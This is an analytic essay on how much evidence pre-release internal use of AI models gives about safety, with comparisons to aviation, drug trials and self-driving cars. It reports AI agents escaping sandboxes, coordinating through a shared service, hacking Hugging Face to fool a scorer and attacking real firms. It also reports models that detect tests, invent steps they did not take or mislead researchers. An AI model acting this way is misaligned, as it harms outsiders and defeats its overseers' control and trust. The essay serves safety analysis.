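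Doctors have long used the rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon, and takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley on whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate much above 10 per cent, but cannot tell patients that the complication doesn't happen.

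The same calculation shows how little 300 hours of test flying proves by itself. If each hour counts as a trial, 300 hours without a failure bound the failure rate only at 1 in 100 hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the usual requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, which is ten million times stricter. This requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it for one critical system would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

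Establishing the figure directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

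Littlewood and Strigini point out that an observer who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and then watches it run for some period without failure, should give even odds that it will run for as long again. After 300 hours without failure, for example, the observer should give a 50% chance that the system will get through the next 300.

### How aviation closes the gap

Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and engineers had good reason to expect this before airliners had flown billions of hours. Their confidence came mostly from analysis and redundancy. Engineers measure how often each part fails, which is feasible because single parts fail fairly often and engineers can test many at once or use records from earlier aircraft. They then work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic, and duplicate parts so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

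Duplicating a component can greatly reduce the chance of failure. Suppose a flight computer has a hardware fault once in 100,000 hours. A maker could support that figure by running 100 computers for about four months without a fault. If two such computers fail independently, and either can fly the aircraft alone, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion. The maker can calculate this figure from the tests of single computers and the assumption of independence, without having to observe it directly.

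The assumption that computers fail independently is often reasonable for physical faults. Butler and Finelli accept it for computers with separate housings and power supplies that are electrically isolated and shielded from the environment. They reject it for software and other design faults. Two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same input at the same moment, however well the machines are separated.

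Having separate teams write different programs for the same job helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one team's program to fail is more likely to cause another's to fail.

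Testing can't easily justify the assumption that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no coincident failures. Anyone who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version voting system by a factor of more than 300.

Aviation has not closed the gap for software by measurement. The one-in-a-billion requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote excludes software faults, and certification relies on careful development practices instead. Looking back after about two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought that these practices did not guarantee extreme reliability and that there was little hard evidence of how much they helped. Others have defended this approach,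 arguing that nobody can demonstrate such a low failure rate anyway.

AI developers are in a worse position than the makers of flight software. They can't inspect a model's weights as a programmer inspects code, and they have no specification against which to prove the model correct. They can add redundancy by having a second model monitor the first, but the two may share blind spots. Anthropic tried some new monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 attack and found that they would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the real systems as simulated. In a case like this, multiplying the failure rates of model and monitor would greatly understate the chance that both fail.

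### A worked example

The rule of three can show how much evidence a long period of internal use with no observed failures would provide. The inputs below are assumptions for a large developer, chosen to be generous to the argument. The 42 days match the interval between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Staff using the model | 3,000 |
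| Tasks per person per day | 20 |
| Days of use, including weekends | 42 |
| Serious failures | 0 |
| Weekly users after general release | 1.2 billion |
| Tasks per user per week | 10 |

The staff complete 3,000 × 20 × 42 = 2.52 million tasks. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by 2.52 million, or about 1.2 per million tasks. After release, the public gives the model 12 billion tasks a week. At the upper bound, about 14,000 of those would fail every week, which is compatible with the staff having seen no failures.

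This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But an observer with no other information should give the model only an even chance of completing another 2.52 million tasks without a failure, and the public would submit that many in a little over two minutes.

Whether 14,000 failures a week would be tolerable depends on what they are. Nobody will care about badly formatted tables, but if the failures are destroyed customer records or dangerous medical advice, a company could hardly call the model safe on this evidence.

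The example also shows that this much internal use can rule out common failures, and even fairly rare ones, under the conditions in which the staff work. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would show up about 250 times in six weeks, so staff who could recognise it would almost certainly notice it. An evaluation with 1,000 test cases would probably not trigger it.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2022), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to using the rule of three in this bare form because it ignores what people already know, and because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when used in a later decision. They prefer to combine the clean record with an honest estimate of the risk made beforehand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions a related oddity in drug safety, where the rule can overstate the frequency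 of an unobserved side effect.

The objection is right in principle, because a developer has test results, training records and experience with earlier models as well as a count of clean tasks. But Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior belief needs a scientific basis, and they show that a short test adds little to it. In one of their examples, an observer who tests a system for only a thousand hours can be confident of a million hours between failures only by believing in roughly that figure before the test. Experience with frontier models gives little support for such optimism, since both OpenAI and Anthropic saw failures in internal use that they had not expected from their earlier tests.

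### Why the true rate could be higher

The ceiling of 14,000 is optimistic because it assumes that somebody noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If staff and monitors together would catch only one serious failure in ten, the 2.52 million tasks provide only as much evidence as 252,000 tasks in which every failure would be caught, and the ceiling rises to about 143,000 failures a week. Some AI failures are easy to overlook. In its 24-hour review, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview sometimes invented steps it had not carried out, and that the model's competence made this harder to spot.

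The count should also restart when the model changes, as Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly did during its 42 days. Anthropic was responding to what staff had found, so the changes probably made the model safer, but some of the experience came from versions that nobody would release. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that the only way to be sure from testing alone is to run the repaired system for a long time. If the final version in the example had been in use for only the last 10 days, its own record would cover 600,000 tasks, and the ceiling would be 60,000 failures a week. Discarding all the earlier evidence would be too strict, though, since the versions have much in common.

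They also found that this kind of testing has diminishing returns. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold, because early testing had exposed the frequent faults and only rare ones remained. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single company could reasonably ignore such a fault, but if a million copies of the program ran continuously, each of these faults would cause about 200 errors a year.

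The tasks may also not be independent. The 3,000 employees share an employer, a code base and a set of tools, and many of their 20 daily tasks will be variations on the same job. A thousand similar requests to tidy up similar code are closer to one trial than to a thousand. In an extreme case, whether the model fails might depend only on a person's habits and circumstances, so each employee would count as a single trial. The clean record would then cover 3,000 trials, and the bound would be one user in a thousand, or 1.2 million members of the public.

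A more serious problem is that staff are unlike the public. AI company employees are mostly well-educated adults who understand the technology and use it for technical work, while the public includes children, people in distress, people who believe whatever the model tells them, and speakers of languages that few of the staff know. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Anthropic similarly warns that the very low rate of cover-ups it reports might be higher where the work gives more opportunity for them.

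OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Suppose that such conversations make up 2 per cent of the public's tasks but only 1 in 10,000 of the staff's tasks at work. The staff would then have had 252 of them. Even if none of those failed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, the public's 240 million such conversations a week would include nearly 2.9 million failures. This is easy to miss in the staff's total of 2.52 million tasks, because almost all of them were about something else.

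Few employees attack the system either. A member of the public who wants help with a crime may try hundreds of approaches, and can repeat and share any that works. Such failures have no fixed rate that a developer could estimate from a sample of friendly users. Developers hire red teams to look for these failures by deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, but this is evaluation rather than ordinary use, and it depends on somebody thinking of the right attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

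Many internal versions have wider access and lighter safeguards than public ones. Internal use may therefore be a harsher test than most public use for failures that involve long tasks and powerful tools, such as shutting down servers. For those failures, a clean record would be stronger evidence than the calculation suggests. It would still provide little evidence about emotional dependence, bad medical advice or deliberate misuse.

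Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs that it was privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish an evaluation from real use even when it didn't say so, in a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Real work gives a model less reason to suspect a test, but an employee's session may also have recognisable features, such as the company's own code or signs of close monitoring. A model that responded to them could behave better for staff than for customers.

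Testing can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and ran two newer models in it. The newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. They might have behaved better if they had believed that the targets were real, or they might have wrongly convinced themselves that real targets were simulated, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

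## Harm to outsiders during internal testing and use

The third premise of the argument for developers going first is that the developer bears the harm when its system fails. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face had no part in the test and did not know it was happening.

### The Hugging Face break-in

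OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a given software weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never intended to release and only a few of its staff used. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to customers. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

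OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. They used the service to leave one another messages and, from 8 July, to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible, and the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's own servers.

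By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of those servers and taken full control of at least one. They had also gained administrator access to a connected group of machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and staff messaging. Some of the private data belonged to Hugging Face's users, and the agents copied part of it into public datasets.

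Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported an attack by an AI system that the company could not identify. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users download, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, bring in forensic specialists and report the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised users to change their access tokens as a precaution. Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions by the attacker.

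The victim noticed the attack before the developer did, which also counts against the second premise, that a developer can notice and stop failures sooner than outsiders can. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July after an alert about its systems, eight days after the agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. It made the link to the break-in on 20 July and announced it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

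### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

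Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the weakness that the agent must use can't be exploited. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed days earlier.

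Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and most joined anyway. Some refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and stayed out. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' intent makes little difference to who bears the harm, because Hugging Face had to rebuild the same machines whether the agents meant harm or were only trying to get a passing score.

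The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the period it covered, could remove non-public information from the text, and excluded the extent of the damage, the quality of its safeguards and its planned fixes. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because there were so many long transcripts, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of the analysis, and they warn that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. The counts of agents are probably about right, since the investigators traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Readers have only the two companies' accounts of what was taken from Hugging Face, though these broadly agree.

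### Anthropic's three cases

The OpenAI disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes each case.

All three models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers. In its instructions, Anthropic described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment.

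In the first case, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued the attack.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

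In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic began its search only because of another company's accident, and without it the people affected might never have learned that someone else's test had harmed them.

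Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been misinformed and had used access that was left open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out. This seems a fair account of the models' behavior, although it fits Opus 4.7 less well than the other two. It doesn't help Anthropic on consent, because Anthropic and its partner were responsible for checking whether access was open.

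### The death in Tempe

Other developers harmed bystanders during tests before AI companies did. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Once the software detected the emergency, it waited a second before acting, a delay that Uber had added to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted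 emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when someone watches a machine that rarely fails. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The board listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

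Uber stopped its road tests after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber returned to public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in each car, removed the one-second delay, and left the factory braking system on. Submitting safety assessments was voluntary, so the board recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit them before testing on public roads, and that the regulators evaluate them.

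The premise that the developer bears the harm holds only if nobody else bears a serious share of it. Uber lost money and reputation, and its operator faced prosecution, but Herzberg, who was killed, had never agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems, and the company had to shut down and rebuild much of what they had touched, but this did not reduce the harm to Hugging Face.

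### Who was harmed and who had agreed

Almost all the cases in which AI agents harmed outsiders occurred during evaluations, when nobody was relying on the system for work. The proposal is that developers should use their systems for real work, so only harm that arises in such work is direct evidence against it.

| System | Activity | Who was harmed | Who had agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May 2026 | Training | Hugging Face users whose exposed credentials the agents used | OpenAI |
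| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Evaluation | Hugging Face, some of its users and customers of two other services | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Evaluation | A company that shared its name with a fictional one | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | A security company and others who ran the package | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Anthropic's research model | Evaluation | A company the model found by scanning | Anthropic and Irregular |
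| Claude Mythos Preview | Ordinary internal work | Anthropic and its staff | Anthropic |
| Uber's test car | Evaluation on public roads | A pedestrian | Uber and its operator |

The May row comes from the part of OpenAI's technical report on events before the break-in. Agents in training runs had used credentials they found publicly to create pages on Hugging Face and run a small program there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, and the harm was slight. But it happened during training, before anyone began evaluating the finished model, so a rule that governs only testing and use would not have covered it.

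In the clearest published examples of harm in ordinary internal work, Claude Mythos Preview ended evaluation jobs and leaked technical material. Both incidents hurt Anthropic and its staff, as we would expect if the third premise is true. The employees had agreed to these risks only in the loose sense that people accept the risks of their workplace.

Some evidence supports the claim that the danger to outsiders comes from evaluation rather than from a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI had been running automated monitors on "a significant majority" of its staff's coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the incident happened. So it was monitoring agents doing ordinary work more closely than agents whose safeguards it had removed and whose task was to hack. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that adding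 ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Staff who use a model with the customers' safeguards in place therefore run a much smaller risk than the evaluators did.

But developers choose which incidents to publish, and a handful of published incidents can't show that the rate is low. Kwon and Casper report that many staff also use versions with fewer safeguards than customers get. Agents doing ordinary work often have an internet connection and permission to change things, which OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to deny. A coding agent that destroys a shared database would hurt every customer whose data is in it. The evaluation cases show that current models can reach outsiders, but how often they will do so in ordinary work is still largely unknown.

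These cases also give little support to critics of internal use. Most of the known victims were harmed by evaluations, so critics who would replace internal use with more thorough evaluation still have to explain how to keep the evaluations from harming outsiders.

### A boundary that holds against the system

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, compares the July incident to an aircraft that crashes during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* presents this comparison alongside a contrasting hypothetical, in which General Motors gives its employees souped-up trucks whose engines work only inside a closed arena. The employees might wreck the trucks and injure themselves, but nobody outside would be in danger.

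Whether a test can harm outsiders depends on what the system can affect. If everyone within its range has agreed to the test, any harm falls only on the developer and people who accepted the risk. A developer testing a system that could reach the whole internet can't get everyone's agreement, so the only option is to limit the system's range to people who have agreed. This requires a boundary, like the areas used for flight-testing aircraft.

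The boundary has to be much stronger for an AI agent than for a truck. An engineer can work out how hard a truck might hit the arena wall and build the wall to withstand it. But OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses in their boundary, told other agents where to find them, and tried to get past access controls. What an agent can affect therefore depends on what it can reach by trying, including through faults that the developer doesn't know about, and its permissions may be a poor guide. So the third premise requires a test area whose boundary holds even when the system being tested tries to get past it.

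A boundary can fail this condition because it isn't where the developer thinks it is, as in Anthropic's cases, or because it doesn't hold, as in OpenAI's. The first problem is much easier to fix, because someone can check before each evaluation whether the machines are online. Anthropic says careful checks of this kind could have prevented its incidents.

The second is harder, partly because of the number of attempts. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that none succeeds is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. So a sandbox that would almost always hold a single agent would almost certainly let at least one of the 10,000 out. OpenAI's situation was worse because its agents weren't independent, and one that found an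 exit could tell the others.

Testing a model's hacking ability inside a sandbox is also circular. The developer runs the test because it doesn't yet know how good the model is at getting through defences, but it needs to know that to build a sandbox that will hold. Aircraft testers avoid this problem by flying far from towns, which protects the towns whatever turns out to be wrong with the aircraft. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of machines with no physical connection to any outside network. Short of that, a developer can design the sandbox to hold a model considerably better at hacking than the one it expects, use several barriers that don't share components, and start with a few agents. OpenAI's sandboxes all relied on one package service, so a single weak point gave access to everything beyond it.

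### How much contact realistic testing needs

An obvious objection to sealing tests off completely is that it makes them less informative. Agents do useful work by installing software, reading current web pages, logging in to services and sending messages, and a test that blocks these actions can't show how an agent handles them. OpenAI gave its sandboxes access to the package service for this reason. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to testing against the risk. Uber could make a similar case for testing on city streets, since no closed track has as many kinds of pedestrian as a city.

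The reply is correct about ordinary work, but contact with the world comes in degrees. An agent can read stored copies of web pages, install packages the developer has already checked, and send e-mail to accounts the developer owns. If a test needs a real target, the developer can ask for permission to use one. Companies already pay security specialists to attack their systems under contracts that limit what the attackers may touch, and a company could agree to similar terms for an AI agent. A company that agreed would not be an outsider, though its customers might be.

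None of these substitutes is perfect, since a stored page can't respond to what the agent does and a willing target knows to expect a test. They can also fail to keep agents from affecting outsiders. An OpenAI service was supposed to give some agents controlled access to the web, but in May agents in training used it to write to Hugging Face as well as read from it. The need for realism justifies only the contact that a particular test requires. It didn't require OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended, and Uber could have kept a second employee in the car without making the test less realistic.

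The case for letting a model contact the outside world is stronger when a developer is using it for its own work than when it is only testing it, because real work often requires such contact. The contact is also easier to limit than it may seem, since much of what a developer's staff do involves the company's own code and data. A model could spend its first weeks on that work, with no way to send anything outside the company. Tasks that need live access could wait until the model's record on internal work is good enough, although a good record would be weak evidence about rare failures.

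### What the companies changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym altogether, shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It removed the package service from its sandboxes and at first blocked all their outgoing connections. Under its new rules, high-risk research tasks may not reach the internet even indirectly, though some may use a service that supplies stored copies of pages. Other research tasks need case-by-case approval for live access. Two separate layers of network controls enforce these rules, so a fault in one should not be enough to let an agent out.

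OpenAI also extended its monitors to all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the most serious kind of alert goes off, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors on this kind of behaviour after seeing the incident, so the claim gives little assurance that they would catch a different kind of incident.

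Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor evaluations more continuously and to check the firms that supply them more strictly. It also suggested a much simpler measure, telling the model plainly which systems it may attack. This would probably help with a model that is mistaken about where it is, but it would do less for one like OpenAI's, which spent days trying to get round instructions that restricted it to the intended weakness.

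Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic, and it also makes any task with an unstated need for a connection impossible. In one of OpenAI's training runs in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files stored online but had no internet access. The agent kept trying and attacked the package service in an attempt to get out. Impossible tasks were also a large part of why the agents went to Hugging Face. A developer that seals its sandboxes therefore has to find and remove the tasks that no longer work inside them, or train its models to report that a task is impossible and stop. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for doing that.

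The restrictions have slowed OpenAI down. In late August, some research was slowly resuming, some was waiting for upgrades, and the company's largest planned training run was still paused. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to examine OpenAI's new boundary, so outsiders have to take it on trust that the boundary would hold against the next model.

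## Widening access in stages

A sealed sandbox can protect outsiders only until a model has to do real work. After that, the developer can limit the damage by giving access to a few users at a time and watching what happens before adding more. This relies on the second premise of the argument for developers going first, which is that the developer can notice and stop a failure sooner than outside users can.

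Most frontier models run on computers that the developer controls, even when customers are using them, so the developer can still shut a model down after release. It usually keeps the logs too, although some business customers have terms under which it keeps none. Release changes how many people a fault reaches before the developer reacts, and how much disruption the reaction causes. Withdrawing a model from thousands of companies breaks the products they have built on it, which is far more disruptive than inconveniencing fifty engineers.

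### Six steps from the sandbox to the public

A full sequence might look like this:

| Step | New evidence | Newly exposed | Who decides to take it | What should send the system back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated evaluation | Dangerous abilities and known faults, under set conditions | Nobody, if the boundary holds | Research and security leads | An attempt to escape, or skills that the sandbox may not withstand |
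| A few monitored staff | Conduct in long, real tasks, and whether the monitors catch misconduct | Those staff, and colleagues whose systems the model can reach | Safety staff, on the test results | A new kind of failure, or one that the monitors missed |
| All staff | Rare failures and a wider range of tasks | The whole company, and customers whose data it holds | The company's leaders | A serious failure that recurs after a fix |
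| Chosen partners | Behaviour on unfamiliar systems | The partners and their customers | The company's leaders, and each partner for itself | A serious failure that staff never met |
| Paying customers | Misuse, and many more trades and languages | Customers and the people they deal with | The company's leaders | A method of misuse that the developer can't quickly block |
| Everyone | Use by children, people in distress and anonymous attackers | The public | The company's leaders | Harm that grows with the number of users |

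A developer that hosts the model itself can reverse any of these steps, but not once it has published the weights, because other people then have copies.

Extending access from a few staff to all staff helps a developer find rare failures much sooner. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Twenty people who each give the model 20 tasks a day would need 75 days to complete that many, while 3,000 people working at the same rate would need half a day. A small first group will catch the common failures and limit the damage they do, but it will probably miss the rare ones, however carefully the developer watches.

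Later stages can also correct the findings of earlier ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what people usually fear. Models that scored better on the test still tended to behave better in production. So a test may rank two models correctly but give the wrong failure rate for both, and the developer will find that out only by letting people use them.

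A developer can widen a release by adding users, giving the model more permissions, removing some of its filters or checking its work less often. A model with administrator rights and 50 users may be able to do more harm than a chatbot with 50 million, so a developer that tracks only the number of users can miss a large increase in risk.

### How long to wait

Drug researchers learned to space out volunteers' first doses of a new drug from a trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London on 13 March 2006. The trial tested TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, which the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. No human had received it before, but monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times larger. The trial's staff gave it to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart, and gave two others a placebo. Within 90 minutes of their doses, all six who received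 the drug were having a violent immune reaction. They went into intensive care with failing organs. All of them survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The men had received the drug one at a time, so the trial was formally staged. But the reaction took about an hour to appear, which was longer than the gaps between doses, so all six had received the drug by the time anyone recognised it. If someone exposes one new person every i minutes, needs d minutes to notice a harm and needs s more minutes to stop, about (d + s)/i further people will be exposed before the stop takes effect. With ten-minute gaps and an hour's delay, that is six people, or roughly the whole trial.

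A British government expert group led by the pharmacologist Gordon Duff recommended later that year that researchers dose one person first and wait long enough to see the likely reactions before dosing the next. European guidance has called for this since 2007. The length of the wait depends on the drug. Under the 2017 revision of the guidance, researchers should also write stopping rules into the protocol, such as stopping after a single serious reaction that the drug may have caused.

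The revision followed a second disaster, in Rennes in January 2016. Six men were taking daily doses of an experimental drug called BIA 10-2474. One fell ill on the evening of the fifth day and went to hospital. The interval between doses had been long enough to reveal the harm, but the next morning the staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The first man died a week later, and several of the others suffered neurological injuries.

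The same calculation shows that, for AI, the delay in noticing a problem matters. OpenAI took about a day to roll out its sycophantic GPT-4o update and about three days to see that something was wrong. By then, everyone due to receive the update already had it. The company now has a much faster way to stop a model. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It also stops the output if Control Room itself becomes unavailable, as a safety device should.

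Deciding to press the button takes longer. Under rules it published in August 2026, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up a concern, and staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. In a slow case an hour could pass, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of the total. OpenAI has shortened the delay in one important case, since a research model that reaches the internet now triggers an automatic pause. Even an hour would have been fast enough for the Hugging Face break-in, which took days.

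The second premise therefore looks sound for harms that are quick and visible to a monitor, but it is much weaker for slow ones. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, OpenAI describes a model that alters evaluation code, generates unsuitable training data or gives researchers misleading accounts of experiments. According to the card, such work may look ordinary and do no immediate harm but could damage the safety of later models (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It could take months or years for anyone to notice. No developer will hold every model at one step for that long, so developers have to look for this kind of harm rather than wait for it to appear.

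### Driverless cars in California

In California, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles controls how self-driving cars move from testing to public use by issuing three permits. The first lets a company test its cars on public roads with a trained driver at the wheel. The second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, provided that the company keeps a communication link to the car and has told the local authorities and the police how to deal with it. The third, a deployment permit, lets the company offer the cars to the public. A company that wants to run a taxi service also needs permits from the California Public Utilities Commission, which allows free rides at the pilot stage and fares only afterwards.

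For years the DMV's rules let companies decide how much testing to do. In April 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles at each of the two testing stages, and 500,000 for heavy trucks. A fixed number makes it harder for a company to skip a stage, but 50,000 miles proves little about the worst accidents. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers. That is 5,500 times the proposed minimum for light vehicles. The test miles can show that a car copes with ordinary traffic, but other evidence is needed to show that it is safe in a rare emergency.

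Driverless-car companies have usually carried their own employees before anyone else. Waymo began giving staff driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022. It then carried members of the public for free, began charging selected users, and opened the service to everyone in June 2024. When it added motorways, it started with employees again, in Phoenix in January 2024, and admitted the public in November 2025. Going back to employees when a system takes on something new is a good habit for AI developers to copy, because safe performance in one setting doesn't establish safety in another, such as when a car goes from city streets to 65 miles an hour or a chatbot gets access to a customer's bank account.

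Employee rides in self-driving cars reveal problems for passengers, such as bad drop-off points and alarming braking. These rides do much less to protect pedestrians, who are exposed to the cars from the first mile.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also carried employees first and obtained every permit. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Years of testing had not prepared it for that sequence of events. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. As an outside authority with no stake in the launch, the DMV could take the fleet off the road,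 but doing so took three weeks, partly because it depended on Cruise to tell it what had happened.

### Claude Mythos Preview

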